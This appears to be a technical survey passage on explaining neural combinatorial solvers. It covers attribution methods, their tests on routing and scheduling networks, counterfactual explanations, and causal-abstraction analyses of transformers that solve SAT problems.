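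DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each internal value with a reference value, also depends on the implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g always give the same output for the same input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of zero for both inputs, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Its attributions can differ between equivalent networks because it multiplies finite differences from layer to layer, and the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences.

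Filom and colleagues report a similar effect in TreeSHAP, a popular program for models built from decision trees. One version uses how the training data split at each branch. This version ranked the features differently for two trees that compute the same function, on a non-negligible part of the data.

In all these cases the scores depend on some aspect of the implementation, but no one can infer that aspect from the scores alone. For example, DeepLIFT's scores of 2 and −1 do not show where g subtracts the 1.

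### Ruling algorithms out

Attributions can still provide evidence against an algorithm. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss an axiom that requires a score of zero for any input the function does not depend on. If a method satisfies this axiom, a non-zero score, computed exactly, proves that the function depends on that input, which rules out every algorithm that ignores it.

In the four-city example, a non-zero score for A's position would exclude the nearest-neighbour rule, which at C compares only the distances to B and D. The sweeping and look-ahead rules would remain possible, since both use A.

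The test is less clear-cut for a trained network. The Attention Model's decoder receives the average of all the city vectors, so nearly every city will have some influence on nearly every choice. A tiny nonzero score for A rules out an exact nearest-neighbour rule, but not a network that follows the rule closely. The analyst then needs a threshold, which the axiom does not supply. A zero score also does not prove that an input is irrelevant, since positive and negative effects can cancel.

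Attributions from many instances rule out more algorithms. Gradients at every possible input would determine a smooth function up to a constant, which would eliminate every algorithm that computes a different function. This helps distinguish heuristics, because they make different mistakes. A network that takes the same unnecessary detours as a sweeping rule on thousands of maps probably does something close to sweeping. But we could discover this by comparing the routes, without calculating any attributions. Exact methods are harder to tell apart, because they all return the same shortest tour whenever there is only one, whether they search cleverly or try every possibility.

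### Scoring internal components

Attribution methods can score a network's internal parts as well as its inputs. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) allows the players in the Shapley calculation to be words, embeddings or neurons. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) apply game-theoretic attribution to a network's units in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*. An extension of integrated gradients scores the connections between a network's components, and *Mechanist* (2026) lists it among its tools for finding circuits.

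Attribution scores for internal values can distinguish the scan from the tournament. Let m be the larger number in the first comparison. In the scan, m is 5 and the output is the larger of m and 7, so a small change to m has no effect and the gradient of the output with respect to m is 0. In the tournament, m is 7 and the output is the larger of m and 3, so the gradient is 1. Implementation invariance does not rule out this difference, because m is part of the implementation.

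Behaviour alone cannot decide between implementations, but *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) stresses that they may still be distinguishable. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) gives an example using addition modulo p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Changing a lookup table can alter the answer to one sum without affecting the others, while changing a shared rule alters many answers together. For p = 5, the table allows 100 independent small changes to the predicted probabilities and the rule allows only 4, even though their predictions start out identical. The framework compares mechanisms that a researcher specifies beforehand and does not infer a unique mechanism from predictions.

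Scores for internal components have the same limitation. A gradient of 1 for m shows that m affects the output at this input, but not that m is the larger of two inputs. We knew what m represents because we wrote the program. In a trained network, researchers have to find out what a component represents. They can test its role with activation patching, which replaces the component's value and measures how the output changes.

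## Tests of attribution on routing and scheduling solvers

Like a game-playing program, a constructive solver makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Researchers used heatmaps to explain game-playing networks years before anyone did so for routing. Their experience is a warning for work on routing, because heatmaps made it easy to come up with explanations of what a network had learned, and most of these explanations were not tested.

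### Heatmaps of game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed papers that used heatmaps to explain networks trained by reinforcement learning. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of what the network had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of a game and recalculating the heatmaps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a trained network's heatmap was bright around a gap, or tunnel, in the wall of bricks. A popular explanation is that such networks learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks are shifted sideways. Instead, its brightness depended on where the tunnel was, even when the researchers also moved the ball and paddle.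 The heatmap was therefore poor evidence that the network aimed at tunnels in general, though it may still have aimed at some, since the researchers tracked the heatmap and not the ball's path.

In heatmaps of a network playing Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The network earned fewer points in each case, by varying amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. In another test, they had the impression that enemies became brighter when approaching the player, but they measured this and found no substantial relationship. They concluded that heatmaps can be used to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

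Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, tried to build this lesson into their method. They studied a network that schedules jobs in a factory. They scored its inputs with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient. In their workflow, the analyst first writes hypotheses in plain language, based on knowledge of the factory, the network's reward and statistics from the production data, then checks whether the scores match them.

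A hypothesis stated in advance can turn out to be wrong, but a match shows only that the scores agree with what production planners expect. A network could produce the same scores while following a procedure that no planner would recognize. Fischer and colleagues note that attribution methods typically relate inputs to outputs and do not give causal explanations.

### Six routing solvers and three attribution methods

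Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, tested attribution on routing solvers in much more detail. The instances had 50 customers and could combine several constraints, including vehicle capacity, time windows for deliveries and a limit on the length of a route. The solvers add one customer at a time, as the Attention Model does. Afifi paired three encoders, one based on attention and two on graph networks, with two decoders:

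- The hard-mask decoder removes every customer whose selection would break a constraint.
- The recourse decoder removes only customers already visited. During training, the network pays a penalty for an infeasible choice, so it has to learn the constraints itself.

The hard-mask solvers had average gaps of 1.39% to 1.82%, slightly better than the 1.94% of OR-Tools, a classical optimization library from Google. The recourse solvers had gaps of about 2.8% to 2.9%.

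At each step, gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored every input for its influence on the choice. The absolute values of these scores can be added up for each customer to give that customer's importance, or by input type to give the importance of a constraint family, such as capacity or time windows. Afifi argues that dispatchers need to diagnose odd routes, check them against business rules, decide whether to accept them and compare solvers. A score for each constraint is more useful to them than thousands of scores for individual inputs, because they think about van loads and delivery times.

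Afifi used a deletion test to check whether the highlighted customers mattered, perturbing the top-scoring customer's inputs and repeating the decision. When gradients were used to score the customers, the choice changed in 46% to 52% of steps, depending on the solver. The log-probability of the original choice fell by 6 to 8 on average, and a fall of 6 makes a choice about 400 times less probable. Averaged over the six solvers, the share of changed choices differed between the three attribution methods by no more than 2 percentage points.

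The study does not report how often the choice changes when a randomly picked customer is perturbed, so these results are hard to judge. The top-scoring customer may also often be the one the solver chose, and perturbing that customer would disturb the choice of almost any solver, whatever its algorithm.

The methods had similar deletion scores but differed on which constraint mattered most. For the attention encoder, gradients assigned about 60% of total attribution to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigned more than 40% to time windows. For the graph encoders, both methods gave the most weight to geometry (the customers' locations). DeepLIFT gave its largest share to a mixed group that includes the decoder's running state. An analyst could thus tell a dispatcher using the attention solver that either capacity or time windows dominated, depending on the method chosen.

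The deletion test cannot settle this disagreement because it perturbs all of a customer's features at once. Suppose two methods rank customer B first, one because of B's demand and the other because of its time window. Perturbing B changes both features, so the two methods pass or fail together. To tell the methods apart, we would have to perturb demands and time windows separately. Both methods could also be right, because gradients and integrated gradients measure different things.

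Comparisons between solvers were more consistent. All three methods gave the mixed group a larger share with the recourse decoder than with the hard mask, by roughly 7 to 11 percentage points for gradients and integrated gradients and about 20 for DeepLIFT. This is good evidence that attribution is useful. Even if an analyst can't tell which constraint family matters most in one solver, they may still learn that changing the decoder made the solver's choices more sensitive to the state of the route.

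### Random weights and different training runs

Afifi also adapted the randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues devised for heatmaps. He ran the gradient deletion test on trained networks and on copies with random weights, rather than comparing the attributions themselves. A ratio near 1 between the two results would mean that training makes little difference to the deletion test.

| Encoder | Choice changed, trained | Choice changed, random | Ratio | Fall in log-probability, trained | Fall in log-probability, random |
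|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | 1.7 | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| UniMP (graph) | 49% | 12% | 4.2 | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| UniMPMoE (graph) | 47% | 14% | 3.5 | 7.28 | −0.40 |

Afifi concludes from the lower ratio that the attention encoder's attributions partly reflect its architecture. But the ratio of 1.7 may have more to do with near-ties between customers in the untrained network than with the quality of the trained network's attributions. In the untrained network, perturbing the top customer hardly changed the log-probability of the original choice, yet it often changed which customer ranked first. This would happen if the leading customers had almost equal probabilities.

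The last of these checks compared gradient attributions across four networks of each type, trained from different random starting points. The top-scoring customer was the same for two networks only about half the time (50% to 52%). The dominant constraint family was the same in 63% to 99% of cases, with the highest figures for the attention encoder.

Attributions can disagree between training runs even if the attribution method is accurate, because two runs can produce networks that compute different functions, and their explanations should then differ. Afifi blames the disagreement on near-ties between customers, because the chosen customer's raw score differed from the best alternative's by only about 2 on average. But the average difference in log-probability was between 8.5 and 9.9, a wide margin, so near-ties probably explain only part of the disagreement.

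High agreement across training runs does not prove that an attribution is accurate either. For the attention encoder, gradients identify the same feature family as dominant in almost every run, while integrated gradients identify a different one. A dispatcher who used only gradients would get consistent answers and would not learn that the two methods disagree.

### Weighting attributions by dual values

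The conflict may come partly from how the scores are summed. Each customer has two numbers for the time window and one for demand, so time windows can receive a larger total simply because they have more inputs. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026) tries to correct for this by giving more weight to the constraints that limit the solution.

The weights come from a linear relaxation, an easier version of the problem that allows fractions where the original requires whole choices. The knapsack problem, in which we choose items for a bag to get the highest total value within a weight limit, gives a simple example. Suppose that the bag holds 6 kg and there are three items:

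| Item | Value | Weight | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €12 | 2 kg | €6 |
| Y | €15 | 3 kg | €5 |
| Z | €8 | 2 kg | €4 |

The relaxation takes all of X, all of Y and half of Z, for a total of €31. Another kilogram of capacity would make room for the other half of Z and add €4, so the dual value of the weight limit is €4 per kg. In general, a constraint's dual value is the rate at which the best value of the relaxed problem changes as we loosen the constraint. If the bag held 8 kg, everything would fit, and the dual value would be zero.

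Dual values only approximate the original problem. If items can't be split, the best choice for a 6 kg bag is X and Y, worth €27. A 7 kg bag holds all three items, worth €35, so the extra kilogram is actually worth €8.

For a decision a, which the network gives probability p(a), Afifi scores constraint family k as

Λₖ = λₖ · Σⱼ |xⱼ · ∂ log p(a) / ∂xⱼ|,

where the sum covers all inputs xⱼ that belong to the family, and λₖ is the average size of the dual values of its constraints. Suppose that the sum is 4 for time windows and 3 for locations. Without weights, time windows come first. If the average dual values are 1 and 2, the scores become 4 and 6, and locations come first.

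### What is the right answer?

Afifi needed a reference answer for each decision to test the weighting. A program made 128 random changes to the instance, altering one type of input at a time, and kept the smallest change that altered the network's decision. A constraint solver then certified that the changed instance was valid. The reference answer was the constraint family of the altered input.

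The test covered three problems with 384 decisions each. In orienteering, a traveller collects as many prizes as possible within a travel budget. In flexible job-shop scheduling, the solver orders operations and assigns each to one of several suitable machines. "Plain" scores in the table use the formula with every λₖ set to 1.

| Problem | Decisions with a certified change | Plain scores agree | Weighted scores agree |
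|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing with time windows | 344 | 75% | 97% |
| Orienteering | 281 | 35% | 77% |
| Flexible job-shop scheduling | 59 | 100% | 100% |

In 81 routing decisions, the weighted scores matched the reference and the plain scores did not, while the reverse was true in 7. For orienteering, the counts were 178 and 60. Afifi had predicted no difference for scheduling, because the family with the largest gradients there also has the largest dual values. The result fits the prediction but covers only 59 of the 384 decisions.

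The gains in routing and orienteering are large, but they may not mean that the weighted scores describe the network better. For each problem, the same family ranked first in every setting Afifi tried: locations in routing, prizes in orienteering and machine eligibility in scheduling. If that family is also the reference answer for most individual decisions, a rule that always named it would score well without using any information about the network. Afifi does not report how such a rule would score.

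The result for orienteering also depends on how the dual values are combined. When Afifi summed each family's dual values instead of averaging them, the top family changed every time. He chose the average partly because it recovered the reference's preference for prizes, so the 77% is not a fully independent test. When the dual values were estimated by subgradient ascent instead, the results matched the reference in none of the decisions on any of the three problems.

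Even perfect agreement with the reference would not reveal the network's algorithm, because the reference measures sensitivity, meaning which type of input most easily changes the choice. In the four-city example, the nearest-neighbour, sweeping and look-ahead rules all depend only on the cities' positions, so the reference answer would be "locations" for all three. The dual values cannot distinguish the rules either, because they come from the instance and would be the same for any solver. The gradients come from the network, but two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, even if they use different algorithms.

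Afifi also examined 64 routing decisions, looking for a small group of customers whose data alone would preserve the network's choice. The program set the data for all other customers to a baseline value, added small random changes, and accepted a group only if the choice stayed the same at least 80% of the time. It found such a group for 40 decisions, with a median of two customers and an average of five. In the other 24, the network's two leading options were usually close together.

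If two customers are enough, the network probably did not need to compare complete routes in detail to make that decision. But this is weak evidence against look-ahead in general, because a solver that does compare complete routes may make the same choice when the distant customers change if they do not affect which route is best.

### Counterfactual explanations

The certified changes are useful even if they do not reveal the algorithm. They are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different result. For instance, a dispatcher might learn that the van would have gone to D next if D had accepted deliveries 20 minutes later.

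In the study of six solvers, Afifi used gradients to find such changes:

1. Calculate the margin, meaning how far the chosen customer's score exceeds that of the best alternative.
2. For each permitted change, such as extending a time window or reducing a demand, divide the margin by its gradient. If the margin is 2 and each extra minute reduces it by 0.1, the estimate is 20 minutes.
3. Discard changes that are impossible or too large.
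4. Apply the three smallest remaining changes, each with an extra 5%, and repeat the decision to see whether any of them works.

The final check makes this a much better use of attribution than a list of scores. If the gradient is misleading, the proposed change fails the check, so the user never receives a false explanation. The search found a successful change at 32% to 49% of steps, and trying more than three changes could only raise this rate.

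At 3% to 6% of the recourse solvers' steps, the search also found changes that made an infeasible alternative feasible. It found none for the hard-mask solvers, even when Afifi let it consider the customers that the mask had removed. He concludes that the difference comes from training, because the hard-mask networks never had to learn how to score infeasible customers. A dispatcher who asks why a hard-mask solver did not consider a customer can find the answer in the mask's rules, which programmers wrote.

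A counterfactual explanation also has to describe an instance that could exist. When Afifi generated random changes without checking them, only 19.3% passed a basic validity test. The rest gave a customer a negative demand or a time window that closed before it opened. This approach follows a 2017 proposal by Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the smallest change that alters a prediction but does not guarantee that the altered input is valid.

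Similar methods exist for systems in which a learned model supplies the inputs to an optimization program. *CF-OPT* (2024) finds counterfactual explanations by searching for changes to the model's own input. On knapsack problems, the search took almost the same number of steps for all models with two or more layers. This makes the method practical for complex models, but it also shows that a counterfactual explanation can involve very little of the model's internal structure.

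### Comparing a route with its alternative

Another kind of counterfactual explanation keeps the instance fixed and changes the route. *RouteExplainer* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2024) answers questions such as "Why did the van go from C to B and not to D?" The program keeps the route up to C, forces the move to D and re-solves the rest of the problem. In the four-city example, the user learns that going to D would have added 2 km.

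The 81% failure rate that the introduction to *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* attributes to RouteExplainer comes from Afifi's own random changes. RouteExplainer does not change demands or time windows. Its counterfactual routes can still miss a customer's time window, and the explanation includes the share of the remaining customers that the alternative route can serve.

RouteExplainer also labels each leg of a route with an "intention", such as keeping the route short or meeting a time window. To label a leg of a route with time windows, it solves the rest of the problem without the windows. If the first move in that solution is the same leg, the label is "route length", and otherwise it is "time window". Calculating these labels takes minutes for 10,000 routes, so a network is trained to predict them in seconds. The network's macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the types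 of label, was 92% to 95% for these routes, but only 67% to 79% for a problem with three types of label.

"Intention" is a misleading name for these labels, because they record whether time windows affect the best move and do not depend on how the solver found the route.

For many users, this independence from the solver is an advantage. Kikuta and colleagues point out that even though the algorithms of conventional solvers are known, their long calculations are still hard to explain in a way a person can follow. A record of thousands of edge swaps in LKH would not help a customer who wants to know why a delivery is late. It would be more useful to explain how the alternative route would have performed, and this explanation would work just as well for a neural solver.

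However, there is little evidence that such explanations help people. Kikuta and colleagues present a single example, a language model's explanation of a sightseeing route in Kyoto, which they did not test with users. Afifi leaves tests with dispatchers to future work.

### Explaining a model of the solutions

A more indirect approach is to train a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate an optimizer's solutions and then explain the surrogate. Garn and Amirghasemi did this for the knapsack problem in 2025, in work that Afifi describes as SHAP-style attribution. According to AlphaGalileo's *We trust AI with life and death decisions*, a press release about the study, the approach shows which constraints mattered most, why the optimizer selected certain items and which trade-offs excluded others. A typical explanation might be that a plan contained too many heavy items. Garn argues that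 such explanations would let people question a decision before it has real consequences.

That is a reasonable goal, and the approach works alongside an existing optimizer without changing it. But the scores explain the surrogate, so they are informative about the optimizer's decisions only where the surrogate reproduces them. They don't show how the optimizer reached those decisions.

A surrogate's predictions can also violate the problem's constraints. In a knapsack problem, if an analyst fits separate models to the selected items and to the total value, the first may predict a selection that is too heavy, and the second may predict a value that does not match the selection. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) treats this incoherence as an error to measure alongside accuracy. It compares its method with separately fitted linear models and decision trees on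 40 knapsack instances of 25 items each.

SHAP has a clearer role when the model's real task is classification. *Explainable Algorithm Selection for the Capacitated Lot Sizing Problem* trains a classifier that uses features of an instance to choose a heuristic for planning production. The SHAP scores show which heuristic suits which kinds of instance, which can help developers find an algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. The aim here is to explain the classifier itself, and its inputs are summaries that an expert can interpret.

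### Which questions can attribution answer?

Attribution can show which inputs a decision is sensitive to, as long as users specify the size of the change and the baseline. It is also a quick way to find changes worth testing. But many questions about a solution can be answered more directly in other ways.

| A user's question | Suitable method | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs could change this choice if they changed slightly? | Gradients, confirmed by rerunning the solver | The network's behaviour near this instance |
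| What would make the van go to D instead? | A counterfactual change that passes a validity check | The network's behaviour on one altered instance |
| How much worse would D have been? | Forcing the move to D and solving the rest again | The alternative route |
| Which constraint is holding back the best solution? | Dual values | A relaxed version of the problem |
| Which instances suit this heuristic? | SHAP on a classifier that selects heuristics | The classifier's use of instance features |
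| What procedure does the network follow? | None of the methods above | – |

A dispatcher who only needs to justify or adjust today's route may not need to ask the last question. It matters more to an engineer who has to decide whether a bad route was an isolated failure. Suppose a solver sends a van the wrong way round a city, and attribution shows that the choice was sensitive to one customer's position. Moving that customer may fix this route. But if the network builds routes by sweeping anticlockwise, it will probably make similar mistakes on other maps, and the engineer could not predict them from that customer's importance.

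## What an algorithm-level explanation must contain and how it is tested

An engineer who wants to predict a solver's mistakes on new maps needs a description of its procedure that is precise enough for a test to show it is wrong. "The network prefers short legs" is too vague because it fits nearest neighbour, most look-ahead rules and many other procedures.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information:

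- Computational level: what the system computes. A routing solver takes a list of cities and returns a short tour.
- Algorithmic level: how the system represents information and which steps it carries out. The solver might store the current city, compare distances and move to the nearest unvisited city.
- Implementation level: the parts that carry out the steps. In a neural network, these are the weights and activations.

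Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that we already know everything about a neural network at the lowest level, because we can read every weight and activation. We can also observe its inputs and outputs, but we lack an account of the steps in between that a person can follow. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories, plausible algorithms with no connection to the network's internal workings. Attribution based only on outputs cannot supply the missing account, because it gives the same scores to any two programs that compute the same function.

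### Six requirements

The table applies the requirements for an algorithm-level explanation to a solver that supposedly uses nearest neighbour.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Stored quantities | The current city and the set of unvisited cities |
| Operations | Calculate the distance to each unvisited city and find the smallest |
| Order and stopping rule | Compare, move, mark the city as visited, repeat; return to the start when no city is left |
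| Mapping to the network | The activations that hold the current city and the layers that compare distances |
| Predictions under intervention | If we overwrite the stored current city, the solver goes to the city nearest to the new one |
| Range of instances | Maps of up to 100 evenly scattered cities |

The order of operations matters because different algorithms can use the same operations. Bubble sort, which Geiger and colleagues use as an example, goes through a list comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order, and repeats until no swap is needed. Insertion sort can use the same comparisons and swaps in a different order. In a constructive routing solver, the outer loop is already known, so only the order of operations within a single choice is unknown.

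Without a mapping between the algorithm and the network, we would have an algorithm that imitates the network but no reason to think the network uses it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm (the "what") together with the place in the network that carries it out (the "where").

The range of inputs matters because a network may follow a rule on familiar instances but not on others. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) judge a description only relative to a stated distribution of inputs and accept a small error rate on it.

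These requirements do not depend on the quality of the solutions. Nearest neighbour fully explains the 20 km tour in the four-city example, even though a shorter tour exists. Conversely, an exact solver can prove that a tour is the shortest without information about what produced it. Knowing the algorithm can help with a proof, but a proof about the algorithm applies to the network only where the network follows the algorithm.

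### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction formally connects an algorithm to a network. It treats both as causal models, in which rules calculate each variable from others. The network's variables are activations, and the algorithm's are quantities such as the current city. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that any algorithm can be written as a causal model.

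An alignment assigns each variable X of the algorithm its own group of neurons, together with a map from the group's activations to the values of X. It ignores any neurons left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

for every change i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the change. In other words, we get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate and then make the matching change in the algorithm.

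Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the network on one input, called the base.
2. Run it on another input, the source, and record the activations of the neurons aligned with X.
3. Run the base again, but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
4. Replace the value of X in the algorithm in the same way, and compare the two outputs.

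Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the outputs agree. If base and source are always the same input, the replacement changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the base input (triangle, triangle; triangle, square), only the left pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, triangle; triangle, triangle), the left pair does not match. If we run the algorithm on the base but replace its result for the left pair with the source's, both results are "no match", and the algorithm outputs "true".

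With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for each of the two intermediate results. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out the algorithm, and its output matched the algorithm's prediction every time.

Interchange interventions can also distinguish algorithms that compute the same function. To find the largest of three numbers, the earlier scan first stores the larger of the first two, while the tournament first stores the larger of the last two. In this example, the base input is 3, 5 and 7, and the source input is 9, 1 and 2. The scan stores 9 for the source, and copying this into the base run changes its answer from 7 to 9. The tournament stores 2 for the source, and copying this into the base run changes its answer from 7 to 3.

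A trained network will rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Millière and Buckner describe research on large networks as a search for approximate causal abstractions. An accuracy of 95%, for example, means that the algorithm correctly predicted the results of 95% of the interventions tested, but it does not explain what the network does in the other 5%.

### Changing the current city

Suppose five cities lie on a line, with positions in km of A = 0, B = 1, C = 3, E = 6 and D = 7. A van has visited E and is now at B. A solver chooses A as the next city. The nearest-neighbour rule chooses A because it is the closest unvisited city, 1 km away. The rule "take the leftmost unvisited city" also chooses A.

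| Unvisited city | Distance from B | Distance from E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 1 |

Now we change the stored current city from B to E and leave everything else unchanged, including the record of visited cities. Nearest neighbour predicts that the solver will choose D, which is 1 km from E. The leftmost rule still predicts A, because it never uses the current city.

We could distinguish these two rules from the solver's outputs alone, by giving it an ordinary input in which the van has reached E last. The intervention also helps us find where the network stores the current city. If the solver switches to D after we change some activations, those activations carry the current city, and the solver uses them to choose the next one.

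If the solver still chooses A, the result is harder to interpret, because the solver may follow the leftmost rule or may keep the current city somewhere else. If it chooses D on an ordinary input where the van really is at E, it must use the current city in some way, so the failed intervention means that we changed the wrong activations or only some of the right ones.

A switch to D would not prove that the solver uses nearest neighbour, because the rule "go to the closer end of the line" makes the same predictions. We could distinguish the two rules by moving C to 5.5 and repeating the intervention. Nearest neighbour would then choose C, which is 0.5 km from E, while the other rule would still choose D. An explanation becomes convincing when it passes many tests that plausible alternatives would fail.

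### A network that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo and colleagues carried out such an analysis on a network that solves 2-SAT, a satisfiability problem in which each clause contains two literals. A literal is a variable or its negation. The earlier formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)" is an example with two clauses. Unlike general satisfiability, 2-SAT has known polynomial-time algorithms.

Their random formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. Z3, a conventional solver, labelled each formula. The dataset contained a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, and 60% of them were used for training. The network reads a formula as a string of symbols ending in a colon and must predict whether the next symbol is "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable.

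The network is a small transformer with two blocks. The first block has one attention head and the second has four, and each block also has a layer of 512 neurons. The trained network answered 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

The first block works as a parser. In each clause, the position of the second literal attends mostly to itself and the literal before it, so it can store the whole clause. In the second block, the colon, where the network gives its answer, attends mainly to these positions.

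The second block tests assignments. Palumbo and colleagues calculated how strongly each of its 512 neurons pushes the answer towards "satisfiable" and found that only 34 matter, all of which push towards "satisfiable". These neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Neuron 10, for instance, tends to be active for formulas satisfied by setting the first variable to true and the other four to false.

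An assignment satisfies a formula exactly when it makes no clause false. Palumbo and colleagues show how one neuron could check this. Its activation would be high by default, and any false clause would push it to zero.

The final step resembles a logical "or", since strong activation in any one of the 34 neurons is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable". The procedure is therefore a parallel brute-force search. The network reads the clauses, evaluates the formula under all 32 possible assignments, and checks whether any of them satisfies it.

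### How well does the description fit?

Palumbo and colleagues split the network and the algorithm into the same three steps: parsing, evaluation and the final "or". They then needed a translation in each direction. One function turns activations into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and another turns symbols back into activations. With these, they defined four tests, which they call axioms:

- Prefix equivalence: run the network and the algorithm from the input up to a given step. Their internal states should match after translation.
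- Component equivalence: translate the network's actual state before a step and apply only that step of the algorithm. The result should match the network's next state.
- Prefix replaceability: run the algorithm up to a given step, translate its state into activations and let the network finish. The final answer should stay the same.
- Component replaceability: replace only one step of the network with the algorithm's version. Again, the answer should stay the same.

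They also compared two ways of describing the 34 neurons. The simple version gives each neuron a list of assignments, any one of which activates it. The more complex version uses small decision trees, in which an assignment can switch a neuron off as well as on. The table shows the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the percentage of formulas that failed each test. Where the two versions differ, the result for the simple version comes first.

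| Test | Parsing | Evaluation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% / 18.2% | 0.29% / 1.28% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% / 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 0.29% / 1.28% | 0.29% / 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 0.29% / 1.28% | 0.43% |

The description of the parser is excellent. The 0.004% corresponds to no failures on the test formulas if "x or y" counts as the same clause as "y or x". If the order of the literals must also match, the failure rate rises to 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because order doesn't affect the logic and has little effect on the second block.

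The evaluation step fits less well. Even with decision trees, the predicted pattern of active neurons was wrong for up to 18.2% of formulas, though a formula counts as wrong if even one of the 34 neurons is mispredicted.

The 0.29% for the simple version's final answer does not distinguish brute-force search from any other correct 2-SAT algorithm. The simple version's lists cover all 32 assignments, so a program that follows them solves every one of these formulas correctly and can disagree with the network only where the network is wrong, which was 0.24% of the original test formulas. The evidence for brute-force search comes from the neurons, where the simple version does worse.

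The decision trees describe the neurons more faithfully but make a worse 2-SAT solver. Under the published rules, two of the 32 assignments never switch a neuron on, so a program that followed the rules would wrongly reject a formula whose only satisfying assignment is one of those two.

The replaceability results also depend on amplifying neuron activations. The translation into symbols counts a neuron as active if its activation exceeds 0.5, but the translation back sets that activation to 2. Without amplification, the final answer changes for up to 13.5% of formulas with the simple version and 24.9% with the decision trees. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that the network may sometimes need several moderately active neurons to reach "satisfiable". If so, calling the last step an "or" simplifies what is a weighted sum.

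To show why the prefix tests are necessary, they replaced 1% of the clauses in the parser's output with random ones. With the decision trees, the prefix failure rate for the final answer rose from 1.28% to 3.15%. The component test results for the later steps did not change, because each of these tests starts from the network's own state and so cannot detect errors carried over from earlier steps of the description.

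This remains one of the most complete accounts of how a network solves a combinatorial problem, but it applies only to small problems. A problem with 20 variables would have more than a million assignments, so a network of this size probably could not use the same method.

### A network built to follow DPLL

Palumbo and colleagues also propose the stricter requirement that one can compile the description back into a network with the same structure and weights, but they leave this for future work. A network that people construct from an algorithm meets this requirement automatically.

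Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, constructed a transformer for 3-SAT, where each clause has up to three literals and no known algorithm is fast on every formula. Their network follows the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland procedure (DPLL), a classical method of searching for a satisfying assignment:

1. Guess a value for a variable.
2. Deduce every value that now follows. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true.
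3. If a clause becomes false, go back and change an earlier guess.
4. Stop when every clause is true, or when no guess is left to change.

The network writes each guess, deduction and backtracking step as a new symbol, then rereads the whole text to choose the next one. To check the clauses, it represents each one as a vector of zeros and ones, with a one for every literal the clause contains. Another vector has a one for every literal that the current assignment has not made false. The dot product of the two vectors is the number of literals in the clause that can still be true.

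In the clause "x or not y or z", if x is false and y is true, only z can still make the clause true, so the dot product is 1 and z must be true. If z were also false, the dot product would be 0 and the network would have to backtrack. Attention heads can perform this check on all clauses in parallel.

Pan and colleagues prove that, for any chosen limits on the numbers of variables and clauses, a transformer with seven layers and five heads per layer can decide every formula within those limits. With p variables, it needs at most p · 2ᵖ⁺¹ steps, or about 42 million for 20 variables. They also implemented the construction, and the resulting network correctly decided every formula in 51 test sets of 2,000 formulas each, with 4 to 20 variables. It never needed more than about 8p · 2^(0.08p) steps, or about 485 for 20 variables.

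This explanation is far more certain than the one for the 2-SAT network, because Pan and colleagues chose the algorithm and designed the weights to carry it out. But the proof shows only that such a network can exist, which leaves open what a trained network does.

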